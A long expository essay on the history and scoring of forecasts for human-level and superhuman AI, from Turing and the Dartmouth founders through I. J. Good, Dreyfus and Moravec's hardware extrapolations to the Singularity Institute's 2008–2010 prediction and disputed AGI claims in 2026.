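# Predicting when superhuman AI will arrive: the record of the dates, including 2008 and 2010

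## What a date for superhuman AI asserts, and how it can be scored

Since about 1950, researchers and futurists have published dates for the arrival of machines that match or exceed human intelligence. One of the most exact appeared in 2001, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small American nonprofit, wrote that its own AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the institute in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

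The sentence is a useful test case because every year in it has passed and it raises most of the difficulties of judging such predictions. The institute named two years within a wider range, used the word "probably", and was predicting a machine it meant to build itself. It also called the estimate a guess that depended heavily on funding. Ben Garfinkel quotes the sentence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and counts it as a failed prediction, which seems right. How badly it failed is harder to settle and depends on what the institute was asserting.

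### The milestones

"Transhuman AI" was the 1990s term for an AI more intelligent than humans by any margin. Human-level AI, a lower bar, is an AI that does most intellectual work, or most jobs, at least as well as a typical person. The term for this in surveys of researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while companies and newspapers mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence, the highest of the three bars, is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

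Other terms describe a route to these levels. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to make the next redesign, until it passes human ability. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that would follow once AI can design better AI. The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence is created, after which prediction is said to break down. The Singularity Institute, quoted in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), explains that the word is borrowed from physics, where current models fail at the center of a black hole. By its account, models of the future likewise fail once that future contains minds smarter than ours.

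One date is enough for a forecaster who expects a fast intelligence explosion, because human-level AI, transhuman AI and superintelligence would then arrive almost together. Otherwise the three could arrive decades apart, so each needs its own date.

Even the term "human-level" is too vague to put a date on without a fuller definition. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, tried to make it more precise. Luke Muehlhauser had run the former Singularity Institute until that year and was now studying forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He started with the definition from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires an AI to match an ordinary person in most professions, and added numbers. The AI must handle 95% of the occupations that the US government's labor statisticians list. In each, it must perform at least as well as the median-skilled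 person paid to do that job, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost.

The cost limit alone could put two forecasters' dates decades apart, even if they agreed on every technical fact, because one might mean the first machine that passes the test and the other the first that an employer would hire. If a machine first passes at 10,000 times the human wage and its running cost then falls tenfold every two years, it matches the human wage after four such falls, or eight years. If the cost only halves every two years, matching the wage takes about 27 years.

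Muehlhauser's own variants of the definition show how quickly dates become hard to compare. A forecaster interested in the job market might require AI to do 70% of occupations, with twelve months of training and at the cost of a human worker. Two of those changes loosen the test and the third tightens it, so it is not clear whether the date should move earlier or later. A forecaster worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any cost. That date could well come first, although the test sounds more demanding, because none of those jobs needs a robot body.

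By the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A strict job-based definition of "human-level AI" therefore describes a machine that is already superhuman in most respects. Muehlhauser complained that published forecasts rarely define their milestone anywhere near this precisely, which makes it unclear how to combine them.

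### Forecast, target, deadline, condition

"AI by 2010" can mean at least four things. A forecast states when the author expects AI to arrive. A target date is the date by which someone aims to build it, whether or not they expect to succeed. A deadline is the date by which AI has to arrive to prevent some other danger. A conditional statement gives the date AI would arrive if something else happened first, typically if somebody paid for the work.

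*The Plan to Singularity* contains the first three, and Yudkowsky took some care to distinguish them. His target for a finished seed AI was 2010, preferably 2005. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date". It was the probable deadline for getting AI working before nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, which he feared would lead to a war that could destroy humanity. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 if progress continued at its current rate and nobody intervened. Someone who read 2010 as his forecast would therefore have been ten years too early. By 2001, however, the institute's sentence gave 2010 as a probable date of arrival.

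A missed date means different things depending on whether it was a target, a deadline or a forecast. A missed target may only mean that a project went slowly. A missed deadline does no harm if the danger is also late, and the feared nanotechnology did not exist in 2010 either. A missed forecast means that a belief was wrong. The categories also overlap, since a person who has built a plan around a year has some motive to believe in that year. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied a large collection of AI predictions, separated statements about dates from statements about how an AI could be built, but conceded that the two overlap, as they do in the institute's sentence.

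The forecast was also conditional on funding. In January 2001, in a mailing-list thread titled *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky set out the order of events: tax exemption, a design concrete enough for engineers to start on, money, engineers, and only then work on the AI. The institute began taking donations that April, and two years later Yudkowsky was still appealing for programmers, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The forecast didn't specify how much money was needed or by when, so at almost any level of funding one could argue that the condition was never met and the forecast had lapsed.

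A forecaster can avoid this by giving separate probabilities for the condition and for the outcome with and without it. Suppose the chance of AI by 2010 is 60% with adequate funding and 5% without it, and the chance of adequate funding is 50%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly say either "probably, if funded" or "probably not".

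### A year, a range, a distribution

A single year gives the least information, because it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A range is better if the forecaster says how likely it is to contain the true date. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that schedule in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). The range is still open in December 2026, but "surprised" could mean a 20% chance of the date falling outside it, or a 2% chance. In 2015, Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years ahead, though he admitted that on another day he might have said 15 to 90.

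A full probability distribution gives the chance of arrival in each year. It determines both the most likely year and the median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, and these can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The most likely year is then the next one, because AI can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived before then. The median is the fourteenth year, and the average wait is twenty years. A journalist could report any of these three numbers as "the prediction", although they all describe the same belief.

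The institute's sentence has a range and something like a most likely year, but no median and no percentages. Yudkowsky did supply these for nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* gives a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% point at 2012, which he thought at the time might have moved up to 2010 or earlier. For AI, it gives only a year. The nanotechnology forecast is therefore the easiest one in the document to mark wrong, because nanotechnology did not arrive within the 95% interval.

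### Scoring

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose two people were asked in 2001 whether transhuman AI would arrive by the end of 2010, and one said 80% and the other 10%. It did not arrive, so the first scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.1² = 0.01. If it had arrived, the first would have scored 0.2² = 0.04 and the second 0.9² = 0.81.

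The second forecaster thought AI by 2010 was possible but gave it only a 10% chance, which implies that it would fail to arrive nine times in ten. A critic who wrote that this person "raised the prospect of AI by 2010" and was wrong would be leaving out that probability. A skeptic who gave AI by 2010 a 1% chance would have put the chance of its not arriving at 99%, compared with 20% for the first forecaster and 90% for the second. The outcome therefore favors the skeptic over the first forecaster by about five to one, but over the second by only 1.1 to one.

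Judging whether the second person's 10% was too high requires many of their forecasts. If they are well calibrated, about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely will happen. A single missed date cannot establish calibration, and neither can a list of misses chosen by a critic. Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and expected a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions to look better. His list does support the claim that Yudkowsky made some bold errors, which was most of what he wanted to show.

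The institute gave no numerical probabilities, so scoring its forecast means assuming them. If "probably around 2008 or 2010" meant a 60% chance of arrival by 2010, it scores 0.36. The outer range arguably did worse, because no AI had exceeded human intelligence by 2020 either. If the institute was 90% sure of that range, it scores 0.81. Even at 70% it scores 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50%.

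### Milestones that nobody can mark, and AI in December 2026

These calculations require an outcome of 0 or 1, and a vague milestone may never have one. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

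They could point to strong evidence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. But Astra's results are uneven. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. The organization behind that test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI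 claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) objected that the record scores came in large part from heavy prompt optimization.

The disputants mean different things by "AGI", so better measurements would not end the argument. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found that AI met some older definitions years ago and still falls short of others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of ability. On his view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less data. Ben Goertzel, another early user of the term, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do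 himself, but faster.

As of December 2026, AI is strong enough that informed people dispute whether human-level AI is already here, but there is no consensus that an AI superior to humans in everything has arrived. Muehlhauser's job-based test seems unmet, if only because 95% of occupations includes a lot of manual work. Someone who gave 80% to "AGI by the end of 2026" gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the judge decides AGI has arrived and 0.64 if not. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by writing down the test with the forecast. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did roughly this with a list of ten tasks, of which a system would have to complete at least eight to count as strong evidence of generality.

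Predictions for 2008 and 2010 can be scored as wrong without choosing among these definitions. Even under the most generous one, which holds that AGI came with large language models, it arrived well after 2010. In 2015, Muehlhauser illustrated how far off human-level AI might look by noting that the most general system of the day could not beat the full library of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977.

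## 1950 to 1973: the founders' estimates and their critics

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first forecasts precise enough to check. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of a right answer after five minutes. A machine could meet this standard, which is much lower than human-level AI, even if interrogators were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

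Turing based his estimate mainly on how much memory a computer would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of it held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ bits. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, which held about 165,000. He expected engineers to be able to build a memory that large, and he thought computers were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

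The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹, digits if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teaching it.

Turing was right about the hardware. The 10⁹ bits of memory he allowed is 125 megabytes, and a desktop computer in 2000 had far more than that on its hard disk. But nobody in 2000 had a program that could play the imitation game to his standard. Language models reached it in the 2020s, using much more memory than he had allowed. Turing had admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

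Turing put no date on anything beyond the imitation game. In 1951 he thought that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", but he did not say when it would start (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Dartmouth, Simon and Minsky

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They gave no date for human-level AI, but their plan shows how hard they expected the work to be. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

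*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its organizers included the designer of the IBM 701 and the founder of information theory, and they had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers already did calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and there was no obvious reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. A critic could have pointed out that the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so hoping to build intelligence on it meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

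The best-known dates came two years later. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

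*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes the evidence for this, which was limited. Simon himself warned that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". He and Newell had helped write one that found proofs in logic. Other researchers had a program that learned to tell the letters O and A apart, one that played decent checkers, several that played rudimentary chess, and a computer in Illinois that composed music.

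The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after forty years rather than ten. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either, although AI systems have done so since. The music prediction is hard to score because it depends on which critics one asks. Simon had already found a "competent judge" who thought the Illinois music aesthetically interesting. Most psychologists did not turn their theories into programs.

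Some people thought the predictions were absurd from the start. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, heavily criticized them. A chess expert quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page had read the articles on the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts in their original context, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

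Comparative advantage seems compatible with the plain reading, though. Suppose a machine does ten times as much clerical work as a person and twice as much gardening. The machine is better at both, but if machines are scarce, it makes sense to put them in the office and leave the gardening to people. Simon himself distinguished what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". The passage shows that he did not predict mass unemployment by 1980, but it does little to soften his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

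Minsky was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon shared this view. Minsky died in 2016, but the word "may" makes his statement almost impossible to mark wrong. In 1967 he was firmer, writing that he was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by 1992 to 1997, and it did not.

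### I. J. Good's moving date

Irving John Good, a mathematician and cryptologist who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, gave at least four estimates in eleven years. They are unusually informative because he often said how unsure he was.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989, with a central estimate of 1979. He wrote that people could then use the machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

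Good's estimate applied only if the brain arrived within the next hundred years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put that chance at 70%, and 20 years was his median given success, then his overall chance of a useful brain by 1979 was 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. If the range held two-thirds of the conditional probability, with the rest split evenly on either side, his chance by 1989 was about 58%. These percentages are assumptions, but they show that Good could have estimated "20 years" while thinking that AI would probably take longer.

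In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good named a single year, 1978. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The machine equivalent of a baby would then cost many times more, and that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7, plus or minus 1, or between about $50 million and $5 billion, but gave no range for the year. He acknowledged that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information.

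The argument uses the time evolution took to produce an ability as a measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. It also assumes that engineers achieve abilities in the same order as evolution did. But computers played master-level chess long before anyone could build a robot that moved around a forest as well as a lizard.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good drafted in 1963 and published in 1965, uses a more demanding milestone. An ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which puts his median no later than 2000. He expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would encourage donors to fund further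 development, which suggests that he had dropped the 1978 date without saying so.

According to Muehlhauser, Good wrote in 1970 that superhuman AI would arrive around 1994, plus or minus 10 years. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gives only "within a few decades".

| Year of statement | Milestone | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1972 to 1989 |
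| 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | None |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 or earlier | None |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 |

The dates are comparable even though the milestones differ, because Good expected only a short transition between a useful brain and a far better one. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved back by sixteen years, or two years for every year that passed. His confidence hardly changed. In 1959 he expected a wait of 13 to 30 years, and in 1970 he expected 14 to 34. The slip was evidence that he didn't know how hard the problem was, and he should probably have widened his range by much more.

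Good was much more accurate about how AI would be built than about when. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly by reinforcement, and to be good with language. This is a reasonable description of the leading systems of 2026, although they do not use the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons.

### The *Life* magazine quotation

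Minsky denied making what is probably the most embarrassing early forecast. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot built in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Other researchers supposedly thought this wishful and estimated 15 years.

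Muehlhauser collected reasons for distrusting the article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when it came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said Darrach described watching the robot hurry between offices, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It described Shakey as able to explore the moon for months without instructions if given the right equipment, but the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

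Minsky may still have said something similar. He later claimed that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Even so, it would be wrong to score the *Life* dates as his forecast. Critics who want to show that Minsky was too optimistic can use the 1967 statement instead, which he published under his own name.

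### Why the dates were too early

Many of the founders believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. On that view, a computer chess champion by 1967 would have been most of the way to a general AI. Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a computer could be the best chess player in the world and be unable to do anything else.

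The founders also expected to learn fairly soon how people think. Simon and Newell believed they already had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems that have no known solution procedure, and that they could now program it. Another history that Muehlhauser cites reports that early researchers saw their ignorance of human thought as a minor problem that would last a matter of years. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Dartmouth organizers understood ideas such as abstraction informally and could formalize a little of that understanding, so they assumed they could formalize the rest the same way.

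Programs that worked on small problems then ran into the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, means examining 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion. A computer that checks a million positions a second finishes the first search in under two seconds and the second in about 26 days. Doubling the depth of the search squares the work, so faster hardware helps less than one might expect.

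The founders also seem to have badly underestimated how much computing power they would need. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the name "first-step fallacy" for the belief that researchers who get a simple program to work are already on the way to a useful thinking machine. The label is slightly unfair, since a simple system sometimes is a first step. The mistake was to treat an early success as evidence of how much work remained. In 1959 Good discussed the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. Good had heard a rumor that it could distinguish squares from circles, and noted that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems about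 it. Modern AI descends from that work, but nobody watching a perceptron in 1959 could have worked out that the remaining steps would take more than fifty years.

### Shannon and Dreyfus

Well-informed people raised several of these problems at the time. At the 1961 panel Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal six years earlier, said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". Computers handled long calculations easily but were clumsy at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suspected these would require a different type of computer, in which a whole group of components performed a function together and no single part had a simple job. Humans might find such a machine very difficult to invent.

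In 1963 Shannon said he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within the next decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought the prospect of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and might never happen.

This has proved largely correct. Neural networks do spread their functions across many components, and they produced little of practical use before the 1980s. Shannon was less accurate about the hardware. Today's networks run as programs on digital chips, although these chips work in parallel to a degree that no computer of 1961 could match. He also warned that most forecasts are too conservative, because forecasters tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. He said this in 1963, shortly before his colleagues' forecasts proved too optimistic.

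John Pierce of Bell Labs, who told the same panel that he was no expert on computers, was even more skeptical. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Minsky bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Neither gave a date, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He identified a cycle in AI research of early success, large claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognize objects largely through unconscious processes, and that the programs of the day did neither.

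Armstrong and colleagues found these points remarkably accurate, and for the right reasons, but they also found that Dreyfus took them too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines.

Later AI systems proved this part wrong. Digital computers beat the best humans at chess, then at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and language models now handle ambiguity and context well enough to hold long conversations. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with 1960s techniques, as other parts of his report make clear. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about nearly everything except how soon someone might find other techniques, which he did not estimate.

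It is harder to say whether people in 1965 should have believed Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues think they had good reason not to, since he had no background in computing and outsiders who contradict the experts are usually wrong. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's report would have persuaded him at the time. He guesses that with less than 15 hours of study he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than 40 he would have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that he can't know this, because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone.

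### What the rest of the field expected

Simon, Minsky and Good are famous partly because they made bold statements, and most early publications on AI contain no timetable. The best evidence of what other researchers expected is a 1972 survey, which the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said in 20 years or less, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

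The middle respondent therefore expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, or in about 2013 if the answers in that group were evenly spread. The 27% were clearly wrong. The 32% were also wrong on most definitions, although someone who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models could argue that it came just within the period they predicted. The largest group's answer is the only one still defensible on a strict definition.

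The answers to Michie's 1972 survey are hard to reconcile with the common story that the whole field expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) calls his respondents "not especially optimistic" and finds only a handful of very early predictions that stand out as somewhat optimistic. Later statistical studies examined this pattern more closely. But by 1972 researchers had had several years of disappointments. A survey in 1960 might have produced quite different answers, but nobody seems to have taken one. Michie's respondents also apparently gave no confidence levels, so we can't tell whether an answer of 50 years was a firm estimate or a guess.

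Several of the most prominent founders were far too optimistic between about 1957 and 1970, but many of their colleagues were not, or had stopped being so by 1972.

### After 1973

Funding began to shrink at about this time. An American advisory committee had reported in 1966 that there was no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government canceled its funding for such projects. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American military's research agency was also cutting back. Historians disagree about how bad the decade was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

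Researchers stopped giving dates. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years". This estimate was more honest than predicting a date in the 1970s, but its range was so wide that it was almost impossible to get wrong.

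Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own research programs.

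Muehlhauser found little sign that this was a second round of failed predictions of human-level AI. The companies were selling narrow tools. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Two years later the magazine reported Minsky's view, shared by the AI researcher Roger Schank, that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned their younger colleagues against raising expectations too high and coined the term "AI winter" for what might follow.

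In a collection of 65 published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to the year when a machine would match their estimates of the human brain's computing power, and their predictions had little to do with expert systems.

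## 1976 to 1998: dates calculated from computer hardware

In 1976, Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued in an essay titled *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the founders of AI had failed mainly because their computers were far too weak. This also suggested a way to predict when AI would arrive, because people could use old price lists to measure how fast computers were improving, while they had no way to measure how close researchers were to understanding thought.

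The method has three steps. A forecaster estimates how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, which is the hardware threshold. The forecaster then extends the trend in how much computing power a given sum of money buys, and reads off the year in which the trend reaches the threshold. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the calculation fits on one line:

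years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current power)

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. AI programs at the time typically ran on about 500 MIPS. The threshold was 200,000 times higher, or about 17.6 doublings away (log₂ 200,000). At one doubling every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, that takes 26.4 years and gives 2024. One doubling every 12 months, which Moravec thought was the pace of the late 1990s, gives 2016, and one every two years gives 2033. He settled on the 2020s, and expected home computers to reach the threshold before 2030.

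The formula gives a date for hardware only. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive also requires an assumption about how long the software will take to develop.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec derived his threshold from the retina, because biologists understood roughly what it does and engineers had written programs that do something similar. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

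The last multiplication is the weakest part. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons, only a thousand times as many as the retina's 100 million. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by size would lower the threshold to 10¹² and bring the date in the example forward by ten years, to 2014. We can't determine from the retina which ratio to use. According to Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec had used a figure in between, 10¹³, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In that book he expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer to do so by about 2030.

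Moravec used chess to check the 1998 figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is roughly a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the near-even match between them evidence for the estimate. But nobody had measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov could use for chess. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same reasoning implies that he used about one part in 33,000, which is hard to rule out.

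Robots provided better evidence, because machine vision had improved as computing power increased. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track complex gray patches, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. On Moravec's scale, 100 MIPS is about the power of a housefly's brain. The examples stopped at around 10,000 MIPS, so he had to extrapolate by another factor of 10,000 to reach the power of a human brain.

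Moravec also attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. As funding fell and the number of research groups grew, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They went from some of the largest computers in the world to $100,000 minicomputers and then to $10,000 workstations, all of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across country. On this account, the thirty years of disappointing results showed little beyond what researchers could do with the computing power of an insect.

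I find most of this persuasive as an account of why early failure was weak evidence against AI.

But the field's record would have looked much the same if it had lacked ideas as well as computers, so no one could conclude from the record that only computers were missing.

Moravec had used the same method earlier. In 1978, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he projected that hardware equivalent to a human brain would be cheaply available in ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then if software kept pace. The hardware forecast was wrong. By his own later account, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS in 1990, a hundred-millionth of the threshold he used in 1998.

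### Adding time for software

Other forecasters made some allowance for software. In 1988, according to AI Impacts, David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years, which would put it in 2037.

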